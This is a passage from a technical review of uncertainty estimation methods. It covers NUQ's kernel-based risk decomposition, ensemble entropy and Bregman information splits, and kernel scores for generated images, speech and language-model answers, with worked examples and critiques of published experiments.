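With N samples and a Gaussian kernel scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, the expected squared error of the estimated embedding, measured in the kernel's own function space, is at most 1/N in any number of dimensions. But the embedding μ is a blurred copy of the density, and at a fixed bandwidth the blur remains as N grows. For a standard normal distribution and a bandwidth of 1, the blurred density at the centre is 71% of the true density in one dimension and 3% in ten. Recovering the density requires shrinking the bandwidth as data accumulate,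 which brings back the rate N^(−4/(4+d)).

A blurred density may still rank inputs well, so a detector can still work despite the bias. But μ becomes tiny in high dimensions, so even a small absolute error can be large relative to it. Singh and Principe use 6,000 training outputs. With that many samples from the same normal distribution, the typical error at the centre is about 2% of μ in ten dimensions, but about 17 times μ in 100. Their experiments avoid this problem because all the datasets have ten classes and hence ten raw outputs. A network with 1,000 classes would face it unless its outputs varied along only a few directions.

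## One kernel estimator for both sides

DDU takes its data-side score from a density model and its target-side score from the network's probabilities. Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ; Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) derives both from one kernel estimate of the class probabilities. The derivation starts from the probability that a prediction is wrong and ends in a formula with the label spread in the numerator and the input density in the denominator.

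### Splitting the risk of error

Take a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the true probability p(y = 1|x). The *pointwise risk* of a classifier g is the probability that its prediction at x is wrong:

R(x) = P(y ≠ g(x) | x).

The best possible classifier predicts 1 if η(x) is above ½ and 0 otherwise. It errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the *Bayes risk*. At η(x) = 0.9 the Bayes risk is 0.1, and no amount of training data can lower it. NUQ's aleatoric score estimates the Bayes risk.

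Any risk beyond the Bayes risk is *excess risk*. It is zero if g makes the same prediction as the best classifier. If g makes the opposite prediction, its probability of error is the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x) instead of the smaller, so the excess risk is their difference, |2η(x) − 1|. For example, predicting 0 at η(x) = 0.9 has a risk of 0.9, of which 0.1 is Bayes risk and 0.8 is excess risk.

The excess risk depends on the unknown η, but it has a useful upper bound. Suppose g predicts 1 whenever an estimate η̂(x) is above ½. Then g can differ from the best classifier only if η̂ and η lie on opposite sides of ½. In that case the gap between them is at least as large as the gap between η and ½, so

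excess risk = 2|η(x) − ½| ≤ 2|η̂(x) − η(x)|.

The bound also holds when the two classifiers agree, because the excess is then zero, but it can be loose. If the estimate is 0.7 and the true value is 0.9, the bound is 0.4 even though the prediction is the best possible.

### The Nadaraya-Watson estimate and its variance

NUQ estimates η(x) with a weighted average of the training labels, in which nearer training points count for more:

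η̂(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

This is the *Nadaraya-Watson estimator*, which *LeJEPA* (2025) traces to separate 1964 papers by Nadaraya and Watson. If three neighbours have kernel scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels 1, 1 and 0, the estimate is 0.9. *Adaptive Sampling for Deep Learning via Efficient Nonparametric Proxies* (2023) derives the formula by writing p(y|x) as p(x, y)/p(x) and replacing both densities with kernel density estimates. The denominator is therefore the soft count of neighbours from the previous section, so the same neighbours give information about both data-side and target-side uncertainty.

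To find the variance of η̂(x), hold the training inputs fixed and imagine drawing their labels again. If η barely changes within a bandwidth of x, each nearby label has variance

s²(x) = η(x)(1 − η(x)).

A weighted average with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 has variance s²(x) Σᵢ wᵢ². With n equal weights the sum is 1/n, so 1/Σᵢ wᵢ² acts as an effective number of neighbours. For a kernel K that integrates to 1 and a large sample, the effective number is about N p(x)/C, where C is the integral of K². The variance is therefore

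τ²(x) = C s²(x) / (N p(x)).

For a Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, C = 1/(2√π h)^d. The target side enters through s²(x) above the line and the data side through p(x) below it. For large samples, and ignoring bias, the error η̂(x) − η(x) is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ(x). The average size of such an error is √(2/π) τ(x), and doubling it, as the bound on excess risk requires, gives the epistemic score:

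U_e(x) = 2√(2/π) τ(x) ≈ 1.6 τ(x).

The aleatoric score is U_a(x) = min(η̂(x), 1 − η̂(x)), and the total is U_a(x) + U_e(x). At equal density, U_e is higher where the classes overlap because noisier labels take more neighbours to average out, so it is not a pure data-side score.

### A worked example

Let the inputs be single numbers, with N = 1000 training points and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.5, so that C = 0.564. For an input with density 0.4 and class probability 0.9, s² is 0.09 and τ² is 0.564 × 0.09 / (1000 × 0.4) = 0.000127. τ is therefore 0.0113, and the epistemic score is 0.018. The table adds two other inputs.

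| Density p(x) | Class probability η(x) | Effective neighbours | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 709 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 709 | 0.50 | 0.030 |

Cutting the density by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the epistemic score by √1000, or about 32, but does not change the aleatoric score. Moving from a clear case to a 50/50 one multiplies the aleatoric score by five and the epistemic score by only 1.7.

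The score of 0.57 is better read as a warning than as an estimate, because the normal approximation is accurate only with many neighbours. Here the effective number is below one, and on average only 0.4 training points lie within one bandwidth of such an input. At a density of 0.0001 the score would be 1.14, although it is supposed to bound a probability. The table also assumes that the class probability is known, but in practice NUQ has to estimate it from the same sparse neighbours.

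### The algorithm

With more than two classes, the Bayes risk is 1 − max η_c(x), where η_c(x) is the probability of class c. The excess risk is at most the sum of the estimation errors for the predicted class and the truly most probable class. NUQ replaces both errors with the expected error for the class with the largest spread. This treats the predicted class as if it were fixed in advance. But when many classes are nearly tied, the predicted class is likely to be one whose probability is overestimated, so its error tends to be larger.

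The procedure works on the features of a trained network:

1. Store the feature vectors and labels of the training inputs.
2. Choose the bandwidth that gives the kernel classifier the best cross-validated accuracy.
3. For a new input, find its nearest neighbours among the stored vectors and compute η̂_c(x), the kernel-weighted share of neighbours in each class.
4. Estimate the density p̂(x), either with the same kernel or with one Gaussian per class, as DDU does.
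5. Compute U_a = 1 − max η̂_c and U_e = 2√(2/π) × √(C max η̂_c(1 − η̂_c) / (N p̂)), where each maximum runs over the classes.

On a sample of 75,000 ImageNet images, 20 neighbours were enough to get close to the best results. Training the network took 49 hours, and fitting NUQ to the full ImageNet training set took another 28 minutes. Scoring the test images added 9% to the running time.

The scores describe the kernel classifier, though a user will normally keep the network's own predictions. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues found that the two gave the same label for 97.5% of CIFAR-100 images. The images on which they disagreed had high aleatoric scores, at the 95th percentile on average. Using the scores for the network therefore seems reasonable on that dataset, but this result may not carry over to out-of-distribution inputs, where the network and the kernel classifier may extrapolate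 differently.

The table of kernels in the supplement to the NUQ paper has an error in the constant C. It gives h^d/(2√π) for the Gaussian, but the derivation requires 1/(2√π h)^d. The convergence proof in the same supplement places the bandwidth correctly. In the worked example, the table's formula would make C 0.141 instead of 0.564 and halve every epistemic score. C is the same for all inputs, so the error doesn't affect their ranking by U_e. But it changes the balance between U_a and U_e in the total, which can affect decisions based on the total.

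### Abstaining

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and abstaining costs λ. If η were known, the best policy would be to predict whenever the Bayes risk is at most λ. A *plug-in rule* follows this policy with η̂ in place of η, as if the estimate were exact. NUQ adds a safety margin and abstains if

min(η̂(x), 1 − η̂(x)) + z τ̂(x) > λ,

where τ̂ is τ with estimates in place of the unknown quantities and z is a quantile of the normal distribution, such as 1.645 for 95% confidence. With λ = 0.2, the left side is 0.12, 0.69 and 0.53 for the three inputs in the table. NUQ accepts only the first, while the plug-in rule would also accept the second, the one with hardly any training data nearby.

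The paper proves that the expected loss of NUQ's rule at x approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the density at x is positive, that the bandwidth h shrinks to zero while N h^d grows without limit, and that the confidence level is above one half. It also assumes that the class probabilities and the density are smooth, and that the kernel is symmetric with finite moments.

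These assumptions leave out much of what matters under domain shift. A positive density means training data eventually arrive near x, so the theorem does not cover regions the training distribution never reaches. The new labels must follow the old p(y|x), which rules out concept shift. N h^d also grows very slowly in high dimensions. If h shrinks as N^(−1/(4+d)), the rate that balances bias and variance, then with a million training points N h^d is about 52 in 10 dimensions and 1.7 in 100.

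A small simulation in the supplement compares the two rules on one-dimensional data. They performed about equally well where training data were plentiful, and NUQ's rule did better where data were sparse. At a point without label noise, the plug-in rule did better because it quickly began predicting the right class while NUQ was still abstaining.

### When all the neighbours agree

The epistemic score depends on the ratio of label spread to density, so it is zero whenever the spread is zero, however low the density. NUQ estimates the spread s²(x) from η̂(x). If all the neighbours have the same label, η̂ is exactly 0 or 1, so the estimated spread and the epistemic score are both 0. In the worked example, an input at density 0.0004 with only blue neighbours would score 0 on both sides. The empty corner of the sheet of blue and orange points is such a case if it lies beyond the blue cloud.

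The textbook (Wald) confidence interval for a proportion has the same problem. If 20 out of 20 neighbours are blue, the interval has zero width, even though a true blue share of 86% would produce this result about one time in 20.

Averaging over the whole training set instead of the nearest neighbours gives a spread slightly above zero, but this is often not enough. Suppose the nearest blue point is at distance a and the nearest orange point at a larger distance b, both many bandwidths away. The estimated spread is then roughly exp(−(b² − a²)/2h²), and the density is proportional to exp(−a²/2h²). Their ratio is proportional to

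exp((2a² − b²)/2h²).

The ratio is large only if b is less than about 1.4 times a. The score is practically zero when the nearest blue point is 3 units away, the nearest orange point is 10 units away and the bandwidth is 0.5.

The supplement does not correct this. Its abstention procedure also requires the estimated density to be above zero, but with a Gaussian kernel it always is. An input whose neighbours all have the same label therefore passes for any λ. A simple fix would be to add one imaginary neighbour of each class before computing the spread. With 20 blue neighbours, the blue share becomes 21/22, and the epistemic score at density 0.0004 rises from 0 to 0.39.

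Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, found a better-founded remedy for regression, where the target is a number. Fishkov and Panov had also worked on NUQ. Their rule predicts only if the data give good evidence that the variance of y given x is below the cost λ. It sets the safety margin as if the true variance were exactly λ, the borderline value, instead of plugging in the estimated variance σ̂²(x). In the notation used here, the rule accepts a prediction if

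σ̂²(x) ≤ λ(1 − z √(2C / (N p̂(x)))).

When the density is 2z²C/N or lower, the right side is zero or negative, so the rule rejects the input regardless of the nearby labels. With the worked example's numbers and 95% confidence, this threshold is 0.003. The rule therefore always rejects an input with density 0.0004, and accepts one with density 0.4 if its estimated variance is below 0.91λ. The same method would work for classification, with λ(1 − λ) in place of the estimated label spread.

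Noskov and colleagues tested the rule on measurements of aerofoil noise. They sorted the data by angle of attack, trained mostly on the lower 70% and tested mostly on the rest, so many test points lay where training density was low. At a given acceptance rate, the more cautious settings had a lower squared error than the plug-in rule. However, they could not reach high acceptance rates, because the density floor excludes some inputs however large λ is.

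They also tried features from a small neural network, on a dataset about computer activity, and their rule clearly beat the plug-in rule there too. But the estimated densities spanned so many orders of magnitude that the usual confidence levels were useless as settings, so they tuned z directly. In a feature space with as few as 50 dimensions, "95% confidence" in such a rule should be read only as a tuning setting.

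### The missing bias

τ² measures how much η̂ would vary if the labels were drawn again. It also omits the *bias* that η̂ has when the class probability changes between x and its neighbours, and the floor on density does not fix this. Suppose that inputs just beyond the blue cloud are really orange. A kernel average of blue neighbours is wrong there, and more blue neighbours would make the estimate more stable without correcting it.

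Bias also depends on density. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the squared error of an estimate from k neighbours by a variance term proportional to log(N)/k plus a squared-bias term proportional to (k/(N p(x)))^(2β/d), where β measures how smooth the true function is. For a fixed k, the density appears only in the bias term, because the average in a sparse region still includes k labels, but they come from further away.

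For this reason, *TabCUQ* (2026), a method for pretrained models of tabular data, adds a "bias cushion" to its estimate of sampling variation. It uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator to explain why the cushion can bound the bias. Any such bound needs an assumption about how fast p(y|x) can change, because one cannot estimate this from unlabelled inputs. NUQ's theorem assumes smoothness, but its score omits the bias.

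### The experiments of 2022

Most of the evidence for NUQ comes from OOD detection with ResNet-50 image classifiers. For CIFAR-100, the OOD images were house numbers (SVHN), indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) and smoothed noise. For ImageNet, they were artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R) and photographs of classes outside ImageNet (ImageNet-O). NUQ ranked images by its epistemic score alone. The table gives AUROC in percent.

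| Method | SVHN | LSUN | Smooth | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.7 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 28.2 |
| Softmax entropy | 81.1 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 82.9 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 51.9 |
| DUQ | 88.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| SNGP | 86.2 | 83.7 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 75.8 |
| DDU | 89.6 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
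| NUQ | 89.7 | 92.3 | 96.8 | 99.5 | 82.4 |

On CIFAR-100, NUQ and DDU are indistinguishable. Their scores differ by at most 0.3 points, while the spread between training runs was 1.6 points on SVHN alone. For these results NUQ used DDU's density model, one Gaussian per class, so the methods differed only in the label spread in NUQ's numerator, which had practically no effect on the ranking. With a Gaussian kernel density, NUQ's AUROC fell to 84.4 on SVHN, 88.2 on LSUN and 85.5 on the smoothed noise. The comparison of density models used the same foreign images as the main results, so the choice of model may slightly inflate NUQ's scores.

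On ImageNet, NUQ used a kernel density and performed much better than DDU. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues suggest that the features of an ImageNet class are too irregular for a single Gaussian, and a two-dimensional plot of the features loosely supports this. But NUQ differs from DDU here in both the density model and the label spread, and the table has no row for the kernel density alone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Given the CIFAR-100 results, the gain probably comes from the density model.

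The paper's discussion of the ImageNet results appears to swap the two datasets. The text says that many methods do well on ImageNet-O, where NUQ is almost perfect, and that simple methods fail on ImageNet-R. The paper's table and supplement both show the reverse. The way ImageNet-O was made also supports the table. Its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a wrong class, which explains why the highest class probability scored well below chance on it.

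Like Postels and colleagues, the NUQ team had trouble training DUQ on CIFAR-100. The team obtained the DUQ results in the table after replacing its gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, but these results still varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. NUQ depended less on spectral normalisation. Without it, NUQ's AUROC fell by 2.9 points on SVHN and by 1.1 and 1.3 points on the other two datasets.

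One experiment tested whether the score finds errors under covariate shift. A small network trained on upright handwritten digits classified digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees. Among the predictions with the lowest epistemic scores, accuracy was clearly higher with NUQ than with DDU, and about as high as with an ensemble.

In the text experiments, the team fine-tuned ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter language model, on small fractions of standard datasets to measure how well each method chose which predictions to withhold when training data are scarce. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, DDU did substantially worse than the simple baseline, the highest class probability, with 1% of the data, or about 86 sentences. SNGP needed 10% of the data to catch up with the other methods, while NUQ matched or beat the baseline throughout. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are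 paraphrases, NUQ only equalled the baseline. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, NUQ beat the baseline and dropout only with the smallest samples, and all methods performed similarly from 1.5% of the data upwards.

For detecting foreign text, NUQ beat dropout on all three benchmarks and beat DDU on two. SNGP was somewhat better than NUQ on one benchmark and much worse on another. These results are consistent with the earlier point that a Gaussian density needs more data than a kernel average. NUQ is therefore a sensible choice for small training sets, though it doesn't consistently improve on using the network's confidence.

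### What became of the method

A later test on medical text was less favourable. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) compared methods for deciding which predictions to refer to a doctor. They scored each method on referring up to half of the cases, with 0 for referring cases at random and 1 for a perfect ordering.

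| Score | Hospital mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| NUQ, epistemic score only | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| DDU, density only | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Best hybrid | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

NUQ's epistemic score helped with mortality but was nearly useless for outpatient diagnoses, where other density-based scores also did badly. Many of those cases are presumably ambiguous, and how well the training data covers a case reveals little about its ambiguity. The comparison tested only the epistemic score, not NUQ's total score, which adds the aleatoric part.

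The hybrids in the last row combine a density-based score with the highest class probability. They first convert each score to a rank because the two scores are on different scales. The original version, HUQ, gives inputs close to the training data the rank of their target-side score, and gives inputs further away a weighted average of both ranks. HUQ-2, which Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced, uses squared ranks, and each side can reduce the other's weight. Hybrids had the best results on the outpatient and coding tasks, while dropout was slightly better on mortality, at 0.49. Both versions need labelled validation data to set the weights, and these data may not resemble the deployment distribution.

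Several of NUQ's developers have since kept the split into Bayes risk and excess risk but dropped the kernel. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) extended the split from the error rate to any proper score and estimated its parts from Bayesian models or ensembles. The final version of that work is *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025). Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) did the same for numerical targets in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*. They credit NUQ with introducing pointwise risk as a measure of uncertainty in classification, but only for one loss and one class of models.

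Kotelevskii and Panov also point out a difficulty with the split. For a classifier of cats and dogs, p(y|x) has a clear meaning for a picture of a cat, but hardly any for a picture of a pigeon. Both the Bayes risk and the excess risk depend on p(y|x), so neither has a clear meaning for the pigeon picture.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) keeps uncertainty scores separate rather than adding them as NUQ's total score does, because if the aleatoric score of a foreign input can be arbitrary, so can any sum that includes it. The method puts the scores in a vector, for example predictive entropy and Mahalanobis distance, and ranks the vectors.

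The method computes score vectors for a set of normal inputs, which need no labels, and matches them to a simple reference distribution where a point's rank is its distance from the origin. The matching minimises the total squared distance between paired vectors, a problem known as *optimal transport*. A new input gets a weighted average of reference points, with more weight on the points that best match its scores.

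Such an average can never lie outside the range of the reference points, so an extremely unusual input could land near the middle and look ordinary. Kotelevskii and colleagues counter this by adding artificial points at five times the largest score seen in each position. In a simulation with ten clusters of points arranged in a circle, the resulting rank was high both between clusters, where labels are ambiguous, and far from all of them. NUQ's formula does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the data, since the nearest neighbours of a point there can still all have the same label.

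## Splitting expected loss with ensembles and kernel scores

Without a density model, ensembles can also separate the uncertainty within their members' predictions from the disagreement between members. The members usually differ only in their random starting weights. NUQ's successors use these two signals to estimate Bayes risk and excess risk.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a predicted distribution p over classes is

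H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for two equally probable classes. If the members predict p₁, …, p_M and their average is p̄, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + average of KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/q_c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected log loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p. Its average here is the *mutual information* between the label and the member, which measures how much we would learn about which member was chosen at random by seeing a label drawn from its prediction. Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

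| Two members' probabilities for class 1 | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The law of total variance, applied earlier to the same two cases, makes 64% of the first case's uncertainty epistemic (0.16 of 0.25), while the entropy split makes 53% epistemic. The variance split corresponds to squared error and the entropy split to log loss, so the epistemic share is defined only for a given loss.

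Mutual information is also an indirect signal of data-side uncertainty, because in a region without training data it rises only if the ensemble members extrapolate differently.

### Noise, bias and variance

Both splits compare the members only with one another. The expected loss on a real label has a further term, which is easiest to see for squared error. Suppose y has mean μ and variance σ² at some input, and the prediction μ̂ varies with the training sample and the starting weights. Then

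y − μ̂ = (y − μ) + (μ − E[μ̂]) + (E[μ̂] − μ̂).

Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, because the first and last brackets average to zero and the new label is independent of the training. This leaves

E[(y − μ̂)²] = σ² + (μ − E[μ̂])² + Var(μ̂).

The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Sebastian Gruber, 2025) illustrates them with a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the prediction for the next toss is the share of heads in n earlier tosses, the bias is 0, the noise is p(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. For a fair coin and 25 tosses, the noise is 0.25 and the variance is 0.01. More tosses reduce only the variance, so the noise behaves like aleatoric uncertainty and the variance like epistemic uncertainty.

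Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended this split to all strictly proper scores, those that only the true distribution minimises. The noise is the entropy that belongs to the score, the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve. The variance term is always a *Bregman Information*,

B_φ[X] = E[φ(X)] − φ(E[X]),

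where φ is a convex function and X is a transformed version of the prediction, both determined by the score. With φ(x) = x² this is the ordinary variance.

For log loss, X is the vector of logits z, the network's raw outputs. Write LSE(z) for ln Σ_c exp(z_c). The log loss on a label y is LSE(z) − z_y. Averaging over training runs, then adding and subtracting LSE(E[z]), gives

E[LSE(z)] − E[z_y] = {E[LSE(z)] − LSE(E[z])} + {LSE(E[z]) − E[z_y]}.

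The first bracket is the Bregman Information of the logits. The second is the log loss of p̃, the prediction made from the average logits. If the labels follow the true distribution q, that loss averages to H(q) + KL(q ‖ p̃), so

expected log loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p̃) + B_LSE[z],

again noise, bias and variance.

For the members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the Bregman Information is 0.511 nats and the mutual information is 0.368. They differ because they take the divergence in opposite directions. Mutual information averages KL(p_m ‖ p̄) and cannot exceed 0.693 for two members, while the Bregman Information averages KL(p̃ ‖ p_m) and is unbounded. If the members predict 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information is 0.685 and the Bregman Information is 2.76, so the Bregman Information separates confident contradictions from mild ones much better. However, it is barely affected by disagreement about how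 certain a class is. Two members whose logits favour the same class by 5 and by 15 have a Bregman Information of only 0.003.

An ensemble also captures only part of the variance. Gruber and Buettner prove a law of total variance for the Bregman Information, which separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the training sample D:

B[z] = average over D of B[z | D] + B[E[z | D]].

A standard ensemble trains every member on the same data, so disagreement among members reflects the first term but not the second. Averaging the members' logits reduces the first term and leaves the bias unchanged, which explains why ensembles tend to predict better than their individual members. Gruber and Buettner add that averaging probabilities instead can lower the error further by also reducing the bias.

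On toy problems, where 64 fresh training sets could be drawn to estimate the full variance, an ensemble trained on a single set gave a usable approximation. A neural network's variance increased away from the data, but mainly along the extension of the class boundary. On the sheet of blue and orange points, an empty area above the band of overlap would therefore get a high score, while an empty corner far out on the blue side might not.

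### Why the bias stays hidden

The noise and the bias both depend on q, and measuring them requires labels. The usual workaround substitutes the model's own prediction for q. The noise estimate is then the predictive entropy, and the bias estimate is zero by construction.

Suppose every ensemble member predicts a probability of 0.9 for class 1, which is also the true probability. The expected log loss is 0.325, all of it noise. Then the labelling practice changes, and the true probability for the same input becomes 0.1.

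| | True probability 0.9 | True probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Bias | 0 | 1.758 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 |
| Expected log loss | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |

The loss is more than six times as high, but nothing computed from the ensemble has changed. Concept shift is the clearest case of this, though covariate shift can also enlarge the bias, because the members share an architecture and a training set and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction in regions without training data.

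### Ensembles on corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) is the historical benchmark for ensembles under shift. It tested classifiers on images, text and advertising clicks. As the shift grew, accuracy fell and calibration usually worsened. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data but poorly under shift. Ensembles performed best under shift overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

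Gruber and Buettner tested whether the Bregman Information could identify which predictions to withhold. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and corrupted versions of both. The corruptions they list are:

- four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle)
- five kinds of blur (Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom)
- snow, frost, fog and spatter
- changes in brightness, contrast and saturation
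- elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

That makes 19, although the paper reports 20. Each corruption had five severity levels, with 10,000 test images per corruption and level for CIFAR-10 and 40,000 for ImageNet.

The classifier was always a single residual network, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Ten such networks were used to compute the Bregman Information but not to predict the label, so that an ensemble's better accuracy would not distort the comparison. An alternative, test-time augmentation, used one network's outputs on 20 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image.

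The procedure computes the Bregman Information of every clean validation image and uses a quantile of these values as the threshold. At the 0.9 quantile, it discards the 10% of clean images with the highest values and any test image above the same threshold. The baseline discards images in the same way but uses the single network's confidence instead of Bregman Information.

Raising accuracy on the remaining severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images to the level on clean validation images required a Bregman Information threshold that discards about 7% of clean images, or a confidence threshold that discards about 14%. Test-time augmentation gave similar results, and the advantage over confidence was larger when Gruber and Buettner measured log loss instead of accuracy. On ImageNet, the Bregman Information kept accuracy stable across corruption types and severities from about the 0.6 quantile, which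 under the stated rule discards 40% of clean images. With confidence, accuracy on the remaining images still fell as severity increased.

The 7% and 14% are shares of *clean* images. A threshold that rejects 7% of those could reject most of the corrupted ones, and readers couldn't tell this from high accuracy on the remaining images. The main comparison also compared ten networks with one. The ensemble's average confidence or its mutual information would have been a fairer baseline. Without them, the result is stronger evidence for using several predictions than for this particular formula. The augmentation result suggests, though, that the gain doesn't depend entirely on training extra networks.

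Ensembles have a smaller lead in newer comparisons. In the tests by Postels and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout found errors about as well as an ensemble, and NUQ's epistemic score detected foreign images better than an ensemble. Ensembles remain a strong choice for finding errors, but a density in feature space often detects unfamiliar inputs better and needs only one network.

### Kernel scores

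Log loss requires probabilities, which many generative models do not provide. An image generator produces pictures, and a commercial language model may return only text. A *kernel score* can be estimated from such samples. For a predicted distribution P and an observed outcome y, it is

S(P, y) = E[k(Y′, Y″)] − 2E[k(Y′, y)],

where Y′ and Y″ are independent draws from P. The score is low if the draws resemble y, and the first term penalises draws that all resemble one another.

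That first term equals ‖μ_P‖², the squared norm of the kernel mean embedding of P. In the kernel density methods, the embedding described the training data. Here it describes the predicted distribution of y. If y follows the true distribution Q, the expected score is

‖μ_P‖² − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² − ‖μ_Q‖².

The last term, −‖μ_Q‖², is the *kernel entropy*, the expected score of a perfect prediction. The rest is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between distributions that is also used to test whether two datasets differ. For classes, if k is 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise, the kernel score plus 1 is the Brier score, the squared error of the probability vector. For the members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the noise is 0.18 and the variance is 0.32, twice the values from the law of total variance.

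In 2024, Gruber and Buettner split the expected kernel score into noise, bias and variance in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*. The noise is the kernel entropy of the true distribution Q, the bias is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between Q and the average prediction, and the variance is the average squared distance of the predictions' embeddings from their mean.

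Estimating the kernel entropy requires several outputs from one model for the same input. The estimate is the negative of their average pairwise similarity. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a kernel entropy of −0.8, while three unrelated answers have a kernel entropy near 0. Estimating the variance requires several models. The estimate is the average similarity between outputs of the same model minus the average similarity between outputs of different models. Gruber and Buettner recommend at least ten models and at least as many outputs from each.

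They also allow for correlated members. An ensemble of n members has variance

(1/n) Var + ((n − 1)/n) Cov,

where Var is the variance of one member and Cov is the covariance between two. In one experiment, the "members" were snapshots of an image generator at successive stages of a training run, with a variance of 0.0052 and a covariance of 0.0049. Averaging any number of them could lower the error by at most 0.0003. The disagreement visible between such snapshots is also only 0.0003 on average, about 6% of the true variance. A cheap ensemble can look unanimous because its members share their errors.

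### Generated images, speech and answers

The image generators in these experiments were diffusion models trained on handwritten digits. Gruber and Buettner drew 20 training sets of 60,000 images each, so they could measure the bias and the variance directly. Across the ten digits, the variance had a correlation of about 0.95 with the squared MMD between the generated and the real images, and this relation also held for an ensemble trained on a single dataset. The kernel entropy correlated about as strongly with the kernel score, but this result is less informative because the kernel score includes the noise, which any well-trained model reproduces in its own entropy.

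In another experiment, Gruber and Buettner cut the digit 0 to about 1% of the training images. After five epochs, the models stopped producing proper zeros, a failure known as *mode collapse*. The bias for that digit rose while the variance kept falling, so a monitor based on disagreement would have shown growing certainty. The result held with three kernels. Making the digits 2 or 3 rare did not cause a collapse, though their bias was still higher than normal.

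Gruber and Buettner trained a text-to-speech model, Glow-TTS, and generated ten recordings for each of 100 sentences. After training converged, kernel entropy again correlated strongly with the kernel score, but negatively. The sentences the model rendered worst had the most uniform recordings. Flagging high-entropy sentences as unreliable would therefore have picked out the best ones, so the direction of the relation needs checking on labelled data from each task.

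The language experiments used OPT, a family of open models from 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The models answered 7,983 questions about given passages from CoQA and 17,943 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Gruber and Buettner sampled 20 answers to each CoQA question and 10 to each TriviaQA question, converted them into vectors with a small embedding model, and computed the kernel entropy with a Gaussian kernel. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a threshold. Earlier work had found that this rule agreed with human judgement in 89% of cases on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA.

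Kernel entropy predicted correctness better than the five alternatives in almost all combinations of dataset and model size. The alternatives were:

- the entropy of the generated text, with and without an adjustment for length
- semantic entropy, which first groups answers by meaning
- the average word overlap between answers
- the model's own estimate that its answer is true

The choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice of kernel. Gaussian, polynomial and cosine kernels gave nearly the same results, while the Laplacian kernel was often worse. The two embedding models that did best on TriviaQA had been trained on questions from its training set, so their advantage may not carry over to other datasets.

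A version without an embedding model compares answers by the two-token sequences they share. With the largest OPT model, its AUROC was 0.70 on CoQA and 0.69 on TriviaQA, while word overlap scored 0.64 on both. With the smallest model on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.52, below the 0.58 for word overlap.

These tests measure error detection on standard questions, with no shift between training and deployment. Kernel entropy is also a target-side estimate computed from the model's own answers, so a model that repeats the same false answer ten times gets the lowest possible entropy, like the confident members in the log-loss example.

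### Regression and the choice of loss

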